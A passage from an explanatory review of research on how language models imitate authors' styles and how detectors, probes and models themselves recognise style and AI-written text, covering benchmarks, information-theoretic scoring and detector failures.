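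Consistency was the best predictor of success across the six models. An unusual style did not reliably make a reviewer easier or harder to imitate. Most models' outputs also formed their own clusters, well away from the reviewers' texts. These models are much newer than those in *Catch Me If You Can?*, but most still reverted to their own style over a full-length review.

### Genres and training

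Most language models are trained in two stages. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and act as a helpful assistant. Nearly all the models people chat with are instruction-tuned.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) took British English texts from many genres, gave each model the first 500 words of a text, and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted 67 grammatical and lexical features and combined them into six dimensions developed by the linguist Douglas Biber. One dimension runs from personal, conversational writing to dense information, and another measures how much a text resembles a narrative.

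For each dimension d, the score is

b_d = (average difference between real and generated continuations) / (standard error of the differences between the two halves of the real texts).

The overall score is the length of the vector formed by the six values, √(b₁² + … + b₆²), and a lower score is better. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 scored best. Its average shift was about as large as the shift between the two halves of the human texts. Another base model, OpenAI's much older davinci-002, also did well. Most other models shifted towards denser information and fewer words such as "here" and "now", whose meaning depends on the situation. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 gave some very different texts almost the same style.

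Genre mattered most in a comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5, one that continues text and one tuned for chat. Their continuations of press and academic texts were similar on the first two dimensions, but the chat version shifted the style of fiction considerably. This fits the better results for news and emails in *Catch Me If You Can?*, since informative prose is close to how an assistant writes. In the one sample Milička and colleagues print side by side, GPT-4.5 also exaggerated the style of a memoir by using too many adjectives.

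The models also did worse in Czech, where the best overall score was about as bad as the worst scores in English and some models could not produce usable text at all.

The score averages the differences before measuring their size, so if a model made half its texts too formal and the other half too casual, the errors would cancel out. A good score therefore means that a model has no consistent bias, but individual continuations could still be poor imitations.

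### Style drift within long outputs

A model might begin a story in Jane Austen's style and gradually return to its own. This style drift would make long imitations harder even if every opening were excellent. Few researchers seem to have measured it directly. Most studies give each text a single score, which doesn't show where the imitation went wrong.

Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained a small model to write stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words in the style of Austen, Mark Twain, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy. The stories averaged 0.893 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the score came from the same judge that supplied the training reward, so the model may have learned what that judge scores highly. The judge also rated how well each story as a whole matched the author's style, so a strong opening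 could make up for a weak ending.

Another difficulty is that repetitive text can score well on measures of drift. *Projected Autoregression* (2026), a study of a new way of generating text, measures topic drift by how much the vocabulary changes between the beginning and end of an output. A standard method that always picks the most probable next word scored unusually well, but only because it got stuck repeating the same words. A measure of stylistic drift would have the same problem, since a model that repeats one Austen-like sentence never drifts.

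Human writers' style drifts too. Milička and colleagues found that the second parts of the English texts averaged 1.5 points further towards dense information than the first parts. They found no significant shift on any dimension in the Czech texts. A model that kept the same style through a long English text could therefore be less like a human writer than one that drifted a little.

A direct test would be to cut each long imitation into passages of equal length, score every passage against the author's style, and do the same with the author's real texts. Shorter passages show more precisely where the style changes but give the scorer less text to judge. In Liu and colleagues' tests, three of the four networks they considered as judges separated authors better as passages got longer, and the fourth got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens. Scores for the first 200 words of one story may be too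 noisy to use, but comparing the average score of 1,000 openings with that of 1,000 endings could reveal even a small drift in style.

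## How strongly a text signals its style

Two tweets of the same length can differ greatly in how much they reveal about their author. A tweet in capital letters with an insult points strongly to Trump, while "Thank you, Ohio!" is weak evidence of who wrote it. Richness is the amount of evidence about style that a text carries per word. A short, rich text can contain more evidence than a long, plain one, so when an experiment finds a difference between short and long texts, the cause may be richness rather than length.

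### Measuring a signal in bits

*ExpressivityBench* (Tint, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people and models convey something without naming it. The model under test, called the generator, receives a kind of text, such as a poem, and a label from a list, such as "joy". The prompt tells it to convey joy without using the word or conveying any other emotion on the list. If the word appears, the generator has to try again. A grader then sees only the poem and the list, and picks a label.

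After many trials, the researchers count how often each label led to each guess. From these counts they calculate the mutual information between the two:

I(s; ŝ) = Σ p(s, ŝ) × log₂ [p(s | ŝ) / p(s)],

where s is the label that the generator received, ŝ is the grader's guess, and the sum runs over every combination of label and guess. p(s) is the probability of a label before anyone knows the guess, and p(s | ŝ) is its probability afterwards. The result is the average amount, in bits, by which the guess reduces uncertainty about the label.

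The mutual information between the labels and the guesses, I(s; ŝ), can't exceed the entropy of the labels, H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which is 1 bit for two equally common labels and 2 bits for four. Dividing by this entropy gives the normalised score, N = I(s; ŝ) / H(s), which is 0 if the guesses carry no information about the labels and 1 if the label can always be worked out from the guess.

Suppose a grader reads 50 formal and 50 informal messages, and labels 40 of each correctly. Before the guess, the probability that a message is formal is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if the grader answers "formal" and falls to 0.2 if the grader answers "informal". The correct guesses make up 80% of the total and contribute log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 each, while the wrong ones contribute log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32. Therefore

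I = 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits.

H is 1 bit here, so N is also 0.28. The same grader's accuracy is 60% of the way from guessing to perfect. Low values of N therefore look worse than they are. With two equally common labels, an N of 0.19 corresponds to about 75% accuracy.

A grader that always answers "formal" scores 0 bits, even if 90% of the messages are formal. A grader that consistently swaps the two labels gets the maximum score, because each answer still identifies the correct label. GPT-4's reversed verdicts in the inverted Turing test would therefore have scored above 0 on this measure.

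### What readers can tell from human writing

Before testing any models, Tint and colleagues gave human-written texts to students at Arizona State University, who made 74 judgements on each of 11 tasks. The table shows how much the students' guesses revealed about the texts' style. The last column shows how well seven models wrote such texts. It gives each model's mutual information divided by that of the human-written texts, so 1 is the human level. GPT-4o graded both sets of texts.

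| Signal | Kind of text | N for human readers | Lowest and highest model, relative to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Line of dialogue | 0.97 | 0.84 to 1.06 |
| Writing quality | Argumentative essay | 0.72 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Genre | Story excerpt | 0.34 | 1.83 to 3.22 |
| Author's age | Blog post | 0.30 | 0.57 to 1.06 |
| Formality | Text message | 0.26 | 0.00 to 1.05 |
| Emotion | Poem | 0.24 | 2.18 to 3.32 |
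| Age rating | Story excerpt | 0.19 | 0.88 to 3.67 |
| Author's gender | Blog post | 0.19 | 0.08 to 1.34 |
| Political slant | News headline | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.92 |
| Author's hobby | Line of dialogue | 0.03 | Not tested |
| Author's profession | Line of dialogue | 0.03 | Not tested |

Single lines of dialogue are at both the top and the bottom of the table. Students could nearly always tell whether a line was cautionary, witty, apathetic or apologetic, but they learned almost nothing about whether the speaker was a lawyer or a musician. Length can't explain this difference, or why students learned so little about the writer's gender from whole blog posts and so little about political slant from headlines, which are about as short as a line of dialogue.

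Suppose a line of dialogue has 15 words and a blog post has 200. The students got 1.92 of a possible 1.99 bits about tone from each line, and 0.15 of a possible 0.78 bits about gender from each post. Per word, the line gave them about 170 times as much information about tone as the post gave them about gender.

Some of the lower scores are uncertain. With only 74 judgements, students guessing at random among seven emotions would score about 0.35 bits by luck, roughly half of the 0.66 bits they actually scored on poems. For tone, random guessing would score only 0.09 bits. The scores for hobby and profession are no higher than chance, and Tint and colleagues dropped both tasks before testing the models.

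A text can score low even when it gives readers a clear impression. Where at least three students judged the same text, their agreement was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet their answers often differed from the dataset's labels, so some texts must have either given several readers the same wrong impression or been poorly labeled.

### Where models signal more than people do

All seven models conveyed emotion in poems better than the human poets did, with 2.2 to 3.3 times as much mutual information. On the political slant of headlines, all seven scored below the human level. GPT-4o came closest at 0.92, and its uncertainty range overlaps with that of the human headlines, so it may have matched them. The other six scored between 0.14 and 0.56.

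Headlines are shorter than poems, so a short form doesn't guarantee that a model will find a style easy to produce. The models also had plenty of room to do better, because human headlines conveyed only 15% of the possible information about slant and a perfect model would have scored more than 6. On tone, human writers were close to the maximum, so a perfect model could score only about 1.06, and GPT-4o reached that score. We therefore can't rank the tasks by how far the models beat people.

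Tint and colleagues suggest that genre and emotion have overt markers, such as particular words and sentence structures, which a model can use more often. Political slant, age and gender depend more on social context. One of Gemma 3's attempts at political slant reads "Government waste must stop, but compassion matters", which combines a talking point from each side. Models trained to be even-handed may have difficulty writing a one-sided headline, even if they can recognize one.

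Models also did poorly on writing quality. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.64, and Mistral scored 0. Half of this task is to write a bad essay, and the models may have written a good one instead.

The high scores on emotion are probably due to exaggeration, which means using more or stronger markers of a style than human writers of that style use. A model that wrote sad and joyful poems exactly as people do would score about 1, so a score of 3.3 shows that GPT-4o's poems differ from human ones. For joy, it described a heart that "bursts with radiant sunshine". Its science fiction included "a quantum echo of someone who hadn't yet been instantiated in the chrono-net". The human science fiction excerpt printed beside it in the paper reflects on comedy as a force of the universe, and a reader could easily label it as humour.

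But the instructions gave the models another way to score highly. The models had to convey one emotion and avoid the other six, whereas a human poem can be about love and sadness at once. A model's poem could therefore be easier to label without being more intense, much as an imitator of Anna who sends only rhymes is easier to identify than Anna. People might also write more obvious poems if they knew someone had to guess the emotion. Tint and colleagues didn't test this, because their human texts came from existing collections.

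Tint and colleagues warn that a very high score may be undesirable, because readers may find the text unnatural beyond some point. They call this "hyper-expressivity", but they did not have human readers judge how natural the models' texts were. GPT-4o may have had an advantage as a generator because it was also the grader. They chose it as the grader because it matched the students' answers most often, 92% of the time, but it also got the highest generator score on five of the nine tasks.

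They also suspect that being strong on emotion makes a model weaker on subtler signals, since the three best models on formality were the three worst on emotion. This is weak evidence, because we would expect about two such reversals among nine tasks even if the rankings on different tasks were unrelated.

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to measure how much GPT-4o mini and a Llama model exaggerate differences between social groups in free-association tasks. When the models took on a persona and answered directly, classifiers identified the persona's social group about as well as chance on most topics, although accuracy reached 83.6% on personality. When the models predicted how members of a group would respond, accuracy exceeded 90% on several topics for GPT-4o mini and reached 99.9% on personality. Real people's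 answers were far harder to classify by group.

The same models therefore produced either too little group style or far too much, depending on the task. A model asked to write "as a typical conservative" may produce a much more stereotyped text than one given a conservative persona and asked a question.

### The same length in three genres

In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a test in which the passages were all nearly the same length. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 fiction writers, bloggers and scientists, all from before ChatGPT's release. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new one in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Each model also wrote a passage on the same subject from a plain prompt of a few words, with no samples.

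Three AI-text detectors missed at most 2 of the 297 passages from the plain prompts. They missed many more of the imitations, and the share they missed depended heavily on genre.

| Detector | Fiction missed | Blogs missed | Scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 5% | 19% | 29% |

At the same length, Pangram missed 25 times as many scientific imitations as fictional ones, probably in part because scientific prose follows strict conventions. A methods paragraph, for example, has a standard order and standard phrases, which leave little room for an author's individual style or a model's habits to show.

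Conventions alone don't make a model's writing undetectable, though, because the detectors caught at least 98 of the 99 scientific passages from plain prompts. The models must have had recognisable habits in scientific writing too, and lost some of them after reading five samples. Perhaps those habits are mostly words and phrases, which a model can replace, while its habits in fiction also include plots and images. This would fit the results of *Catch Me If You Can?*, where models imitated news and emails better than blogs and forum posts.

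Copying could be another reason Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, but only 4 of Claude's and 5 of GPT-5.5's. Gupta and Ishihara found that an earlier version of Gemini copied heavily from its samples when it imitated Amazon reviewers. They also trained classifiers to tell which of six models, or a human, had written each review. The classifiers were about 87% accurate overall but less than 74% accurate on Gemini's reviews, which they most often mistook for human writing. If Gemini also copied sentences in Epoch AI's test, some of the text the detectors read was written by humans.

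Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text as "mixed", meaning part human and part AI, and Epoch AI counted this as a miss. Counting it as a detection would have lowered Pangram's miss rate over all three genres from 10% to 6%, and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. This choice doesn't explain the difference between genres, because OriginalityAI has no such label and shows the same pattern. Copying by Gemini doesn't fully explain it either, because Pangram caught all the fiction by Claude and GPT-5.5 but missed 12% of Claude's scientific writing and 15% of GPT-5.5's.

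A detector may also be more likely to label text as machine-written in some genres than in others. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 10% of the human fiction but only 1% of the human scientific writing. This bias probably helped it catch more of the fictional imitations. The other two detectors flagged no human passages in any genre, so the results show no sign of a similar bias in them.

If scientists write much alike, a model can also evade the detectors without sounding like the particular scientist whom it was imitating.

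### Are distinctive writers easier to imitate?

A writer with many unusual habits gives a classifier more evidence and perhaps gives an imitator more to copy. But among the Amazon reviewers, the correlation between distinctiveness and the quality of the imitations was close to zero for all six models (between −0.16 and 0.15).

The correlation with consistency was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 for Claude Opus. For DeepSeek 3.2 it was about 0.23, which was not statistically significant. The effect could be larger among ordinary writers, who vary more in consistency than these reviewers did.

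*Catch Me If You Can?* gives mixed evidence on whether a richer style is harder to imitate. Models imitated emails better than blog posts of similar length, and one classifier attributed real blog posts more accurately than real emails. But a second classifier, which used features such as word categories and syntax, did better on emails. It picked the right author 43% of the time from 150 candidates, compared with 34% from 100 candidates for blogs. The first classifier may therefore have recognised bloggers more easily because of their topics rather than a richer style.

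An imitator can also learn more from five varied samples than from five of the same length that closely match the target text's subject. When the researchers picked five samples on a similar subject, attribution to the right author fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs. They suggest that samples on one subject show too little of a person's range.

### When a marker points the other way

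A marker can change in direction as well as strength. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some signs of machine writing become signs of human writing when a model imitates an author. They call this the feature-inversion trap.

StyloBench is a collection of human texts and imitations of up to 512 tokens each. For the literary half, three small base models were trained on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain. Each model then continued real passages from their first 30 tokens. For the other half, four larger models continued blog posts after reading one to three other posts by the same blogger.

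Gao and colleagues tested seven detectors that use a formula based on word probabilities and need no training on labelled texts. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, had an AUC of 0.99 on general writing by ChatGPT but only 0.09 on literary imitations by the small model Qwen3-4B. An AUC of 0.09 means that it scored the human passage as more machine-like than the imitation in 91% of pairs. Reversing its scores would have made it a good detector of these imitations, so the texts contained plenty of evidence of their origin.

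In the literary half, 63% of the AUCs across all combinations of detector, author and model were below 0.5, compared with 18% on general writing. The effect varied in size between authors even though the length limit was the same. On imitations by Llama 3.1, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.08 for Austen and 0.44 for Fyodor Dostoevsky.

The reversed feature seems to involve variety. Most of these detectors assume that people write less predictably than machines. Gao and colleagues measured how varied a text's words are by estimating their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the words differ from one another.

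| | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|
| General writing | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Austen and imitations of her | 12.0 | 13.1 |

High variety therefore suggests a human author in the first row and a machine in the second.

To look for the reversed feature more directly, the researchers represented each text by the internal activations of GPT-2, a long list of numbers. They subtracted the numbers for a human text from those for a machine text, which gave a difference v_G for general writing and v_S for personal writing. They then searched for the direction w that minimises

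Σ (w · v_G)(w · v_S).

Each product is negative if machine texts lie on one side of human texts in general writing and on the other side in personal writing. A search over hundreds of dimensions will almost always find some direction that reverses, so finding one proves little. Stronger evidence is that w predicted results on other texts. Across 45 sets of texts, the gap between human and machine texts along w had rank correlations of −0.77 to −0.87 with the AUCs of six detectors. The seventh, which uses entropy, showed the opposite relationship. The detectors also responded to differences along w when the researchers had shuffled the words into nonsense.

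It is less clear that imitating a personal style causes the reversal. The literary imitations came from small base models that sampled from the full distribution of word probabilities, including unlikely words, while the general texts came from models tuned to follow instructions. Looser sampling alone could make a text more varied. The blog half avoids much of this problem, and its results are mixed. The detectors' average AUC was 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.69 for each of two Claude models, but 0.40 for GPT-4o. In Jemama and Kumar's tests, model-written essays in a student's style remained more predictable than human essays, as generated text usually is.

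A trained detector can learn the new direction. After training on general writing, RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.999 on that writing but only 0.53 on the literary imitations. After training on the imitations, it had an AUC of 0.9996 on them but 0.71 on general writing. A classifier that had learned which features to use could therefore recognise the imitations almost perfectly at 512 tokens.

These results show that richness also depends on the labels a classifier must choose between. In the sum of log-likelihood ratios, the same word can count towards "human" in one comparison and "machine" in another. A detector that keeps the signs from the first comparison will count such words in the wrong direction in the second, and will do worse on longer texts. If words are independent, such a detector with an AUC of 0.40 on short texts should have an AUC of about 0.31 on texts four times as long. Gao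 and colleagues did not vary the length of their texts, so this prediction remains untested.

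## What a model encodes and what it says when asked

Like those detectors, a language model can treat evidence of one style as evidence of the other. A model that labels a tweet wrongly may be unable to tell the two styles apart, or it may be able to but fail to use that ability when asked for a label. Getting labels from the same model in several ways can help show which explanation is right.

### Four ways to get a label

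The simplest way to test whether a model can tell Trump's tweets from Obama's is to put a tweet in a prompt and ask who wrote it.

A researcher can instead measure the probability the model assigns to the tweet when instructed to write as Trump and when instructed to write as Obama, then label the tweet with the name that gives the higher probability. This method uses the same probabilities the model would use to write a tweet.

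A probe reads the label from the model's internal activations. The researcher trains the probe on labelled tweets and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning uses the labelled tweets to change the model so that it gives the right label when asked.

Probing and fine-tuning both train on labelled tweets, so a high score may partly reflect what was learned from those labels. Asking the model or comparing probabilities relies on what the model had already learned.

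Research on grammar suggests that asking a model about sentences draws on different knowledge than comparing the probabilities it gives them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one of them ungrammatical. The models' answers to questions about grammar showed no sign of drawing on the probabilities they gave the sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) had already compared the two methods and reached the conclusion in its title.

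*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that a failure to find introspection is only a null result. It suggests that, if the result holds, models may use explicit knowledge to judge sentences and implicit knowledge to write them. A model might then label a tweet using what journalists have written about Trump's style, but write one using patterns in his tweets.

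### Turning a generator into a classifier

In logarithms, Bayes' rule for a text x is

log [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B) + log [P(A) / P(B)].

A language model calculates log P(x | A) by adding the log-probabilities of the tokens in x after a prompt for style A. The last term is zero if the styles are equally common. The table uses natural logarithms and invented numbers.

| Tweet | Log-probability after the Trump prompt | Log-probability after the Obama prompt | Difference | Probability of Trump |
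|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-token tweet | −58.0 | −60.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| "Thank you, Ohio!", accurate model | −6.9 | −8.0 | 1.1 | 75% |
| "Thank you, Ohio!", model that exaggerates Trump | −9.9 | −8.0 | −1.9 | 13% |

The 20-token tweet is extremely improbable under either prompt, but only the difference matters. The second row uses the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example.

When the model in the third row imitates Trump, it writes almost nothing but insults in capitals, and it would generate "Thank you, Ohio!" only once in 20,000 tweets. Its imitations are easy to recognise, but classifying by its probabilities would attribute a typical Trump tweet to Obama. Exaggeration can therefore raise a model's generation score while making it a worse classifier.

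As with the reversed detectors, longer texts can make this worse. If the model's errors outweigh the true evidence for Trump by 0.05 per token, it gives Trump a probability of 27% after 20 tokens and less than 1% after 100.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, show how a model can learn to produce a language without learning exactly which strings belong to it. They gave open models example strings from artificial languages. The models then assigned higher probability to new strings from the language, but also to strings with a single error. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average AUC for separating correct strings from those with one error, based on these probabilities, ranged from 0.59 to 0.78, depending on the model family. Fine-tuned models eventually exceeded 0.99, typically after several hundred examples. Likewise,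 a few sample tweets in a prompt may be enough for a model to write a passable tweet but not to tell apart the tweets of two similar politicians.

Comparing probabilities can still work much better than asking the model directly. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) first had a model rewrite each text in a neutral style. They then measured how well a language model could predict the original from the neutral version after seeing one example pair, neutral and original, from a candidate author. The neutral version already supplies the content, so any improvement from the example should come mostly from its style.

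With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method picked the right author 70% to 89% of the time on three collections of fiction. On work emails it was right only 21% of the time, and larger models did no better than small ones. When the task was to decide whether two texts share an author, two versions of the method had average F1 scores of 70% and 75% with a 24-billion-parameter model. Two methods that asked a model of the same size for the answer scored 57% and 30%. The weaker of these scored 33.3% on one dataset, as if it had given every pair the same answer.

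The comparison favoured the probabilities because the researchers set their cut-off with 2,000 labelled examples. The version that scored 75% also compared each text with ten others from the same dataset, which a user may not have. In the simpler version, the example helped most with the first few tokens, so short texts scored higher on average and one cut-off could not suit all lengths.

A survey, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), describes another probability-based method that used Llama-3-70B and one sample per author. It was about 85% accurate with ten candidates on film reviews and blogs. The open models that Habib and colleagues asked about blog posts reached at most 43.3% with ten candidates, but they were much smaller than Llama-3-70B, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone.

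When a model is asked to classify a text, its answer also depends on how it uses the share of texts in each class. Laubrock told open models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in a study were AI-written. By Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text. The log-odds shifted by less than that in base models and by more in most instruction-tuned models.

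### Generative and discriminative classifiers

A generative classifier learns P(text | label), while a discriminative one learns P(label | text) directly. According to an older theory, generative classifiers need fewer examples to become useful, but discriminative ones make fewer errors when given enough training data. The theory depends on strong simplifying assumptions, such as independent features.

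Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested this on modern networks with nine datasets covering sentiment, emotion, news topics and hate speech. In seven of the datasets, the average text is only 22 to 30 tokens long. The training sets ranged from 128 examples to the full data, which was about 7,000 to 120,000 examples depending on the dataset.

The discriminative network was an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers and predicts the label from them. The generative models it was compared with included a next-token model, a diffusion model that learns to restore masked text in steps, and a masked model that fills in hidden words. Kasa and colleagues call the masked model pseudo-generative because it only approximates the probability of a text.

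| Network | Small training sets | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, trained from scratch | All close to guessing | Encoder best |
| 6 layers, trained from scratch | Diffusion model best | Encoder ahead of diffusion model |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | Next-token and diffusion models ahead of encoder | Masked model best |
| 12 layers, already pretrained | Encoder ahead of next-token model on most datasets | Encoder ahead of next-token model on most datasets |

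The last row matters most for today's language models, which are all pretrained. It compares BERT with GPT-2, and the generative advantage on small training sets disappears. Kasa and colleagues suggest that pretraining already gives both networks the equivalent of a huge amount of data. But BERT and GPT-2 also learned from different texts in different ways, and both are tiny by current standards.

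A comparison that used the next-token model for both methods is closer to the choice between asking a model for a label and comparing the probabilities of texts. One version put the label before the text and chose the label that made the text most probable. The other put the label after the text and predicted it, much as a model does when someone asks it to classify a text. With few examples, predicting the label generally gave lower and less stable scores. With the full data, it scored higher but was less robust to random errors in the text. In the 12-layer network, replacing 13% of the tokens with random ones cut its score by 5%, while the version that compared text probabilities lost 5% when 20% of the tokens were replaced.

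How well a network labels the same short texts depends on its size, its training and the order of text and label.

### When the examples or the genre change

Examples in the prompt can teach a model the wrong distinction. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, gave models five examples and asked them to sort 1,000-character passages into two genres, such as reviews and news. They varied whether the examples shared the passages' topic. They ran a similar test with human texts and imitations by Claude 3 Sonnet. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, with each figure based on 250 decisions.

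| Examples and prompt | Genre | Human or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic, basic prompt | 90.4% | 82.8% |
| Other topics, basic prompt | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Other topics, brief instruction about genre or topic | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Other topics, detailed instruction | 76.0% | 85.2% |

The detailed instruction was to look at features such as tone, sentence structure and purpose, and to ignore topic and length. It removed all of the loss in detecting AI text but only a third of the loss in classifying genre. Rewording the prompts changed genre accuracy by only about a percentage point, so the improvement came from specifying which evidence to use, not from the exact phrasing. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) also found that linguistic guidance markedly improved authorship judgements.

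These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less easily misled by topic. GPT-3.5, the oldest, was 64.8% accurate at detecting AI text whichever examples it was given, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

A model can also recognise style well in one genre and badly in another. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) took 500-word passages in six genres and asked GPT-4o to tell each passage's real continuation from one written by GPT-4o or Llama-70B. Abbas compared GPT-4o with a style embedding, the kind of network that Gupta and Ishihara used to measure distance in style. The embedding method picked the continuation closer to the original passage.

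Against GPT-4o's continuations, the embedding picked correctly 82% of the time and the GPT-4o judge 68%. Against Llama's, the embedding scored 81% and the judge 85%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Results varied far more by genre. On fiction continued by GPT-4o, the judge scored 96% and the embedding 70%, but on podcast transcripts the judge scored 33% and the embedding 100%.

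GPT-4o thus chose its own continuation over real speech in 67 of 100 pairs. It must have detected some difference but linked it to the wrong source, as GPT-4 did in the inverted Turing test. A lack of evidence can't explain the result, because the texts were all about 500 words long and the embedding's perfect score confirms that they differed detectably.

The method used to get an answer can change which model scores higher. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two base models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. OLMo-2-7B led Qwen-2.5-3B by 0.20 points when the models were scored by the probability they gave each option, but trailed it by 2.90 points when they had to write out their answers.

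The first lead is too small to mean much, so the change of method turned a tie into a clear lead for Qwen. Qin and colleagues think models trained on many questions and answers gain more when they write an answer, because they have practised that format. MMLU tests knowledge rather than style, but a ranking of models by how well they identify authors could also depend on the method.

### Judgements read from internal states

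In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that "evaluation requires significantly less semantic capacity than generation", where capacity roughly means how powerful a model has to be. If they are right, a small model could encode good judgements that it can't express.

Llama-3-8B answered maths and science questions, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 graded each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic and fluency. Smaller models then had to reproduce the grades. The table gives F1 scores for the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over the five qualities and three sets of questions.

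| Method | High or low grade | Exact grade |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | About 50% | 20% |
| Asking | 52% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 20% |
| Probing | 78% | 52% |

Asking the model for grades worked no better than guessing, but probes on the same model recovered much of DeepSeek-V3's grading. Fine-tuning may have failed because there were typically fewer than 100 examples per grade. Several of the fine-tuned model's scores on high and low grades were close to 45%, the score a model would get by calling every answer low-quality.

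The probes did not transfer well. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained them on one set of maths questions and tested them on another, the average score for Qwen3-1.7B on high and low grades fell from 80% to 46%, no better than guessing. That drop doesn't support their description of the transferred scores as comparable with the originals. The probes may have learned what a good answer to one set of questions looks like, not a general sense of quality. Some test sets were also tiny, such as the 17 answers used to test fluency on the easier maths questions.

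The experiment also compares several ways of judging with each other rather than with writing. To test the claim about capacity, the researchers would need to have the small models write answers too, and measure both skills on a common scale.

The claim is hard to defend in general because recognition sometimes lags behind generation. GPT-4 could pass as a person in chat but judged most real people to be machines. Its internal states may have contained the right verdict, but outsiders can't probe them. How it was asked was at least part of the problem, since its accuracy rose from 36.4% to 58% when Rathi and colleagues showed it its earlier verdicts. But a message like "On my way" contains too little information for any model, however capable, to tell whether Anna or Ben sent it.

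### Missing knowledge or a question that fails

Hicke and Mimno's tests on novels suggest that some models do lack the knowledge they need to classify a text. Llama hardly ever recognised Marie Corelli's sentences until the researchers trained it on labelled examples. It may already have been able to tell her sentences from Dickens's, but it probably didn't know which style was hers. The examples taught it that, which a better question would not have done.

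In other cases the model had the knowledge, but the prompt didn't elicit it. GPT-4o's score at detecting AI text rose from 65.2% to 85.2% when only the instruction changed and the examples and test passages stayed the same, which is good evidence for this. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues trained Alpaca on its own consistent answers and improved its recognition without human labels, which supports the same conclusion.

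Laubrock's main experiment compares what open models encode with the answers they give. Six base models and their instruction-tuned versions classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. The texts were newspaper articles, textbook summaries, and chat messages cut to 25 words. Laubrock compared the probabilities of the two possible answers to see which way a model leans even if it always gives the same answer.

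Probes separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' answers did not. When asked, the models often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general preference for answering "human" can't produce that reversal, because it would shift the scores of all texts equally. People who read the chat messages usually ranked them correctly (AUC 0.82), so 25 words contained enough evidence for people to tell human and AI messages apart.

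Successful probes show that a model retains evidence distinguishing the texts after processing them, but they don't prove that it has learned what AI writing is like. Simple classifiers that count words also separated the texts well, so a probe might only be picking up word counts that the model's activations preserve.

Instruction tuning made the answers worse on average, by an amount that would lower an AUC of 0.50 to about 0.41. To find the cause, Laubrock copied internal states between the base and tuned versions of two models while they processed the same prompt. From about halfway through the network, copying the states at the question and the answer cue transferred the change in answers, but copying the states at the text did not. By that point, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer, not in how they represented it. In earlier layers, the states at the text also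 contributed to the change in one of the two models.

Instruction tuning can improve answers too. Laubrock also asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and instruction tuning corrected their answers.

Laubrock then tested whether labelled examples could correct the authorship answers. One set of fine-tuning data contained 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. Compared with training on the conversations alone, adding the judgements improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on the chat messages.

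The reversed answers tracked the output of a probe that Laubrock trained on the base model's states for news texts. The model therefore had no single internal signal for "AI-written" that a better question could have brought out. It encoded differences between human and AI texts in both news and chat, but applying what it learned from news to chat reversed the labels. Both explanations are partly right here, because the model had the evidence it needed to label the messages but didn't match that evidence to the correct labels.

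## Scoring a model's writing with a classifier

Most researchers can't afford to have people read every text in a large evaluation, so they often have a classifier score a model's writing. The classifier may mislabel texts for any of the reasons above, and the share of outputs it accepts then depends on its errors as well as on how often the model succeeds.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

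Suppose a judge reads a model's Obama tweets. It accepts those that are in his style at its true-positive rate, also called its sensitivity. It accepts the rest at its false-positive rate, which is one minus its specificity. Therefore

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives

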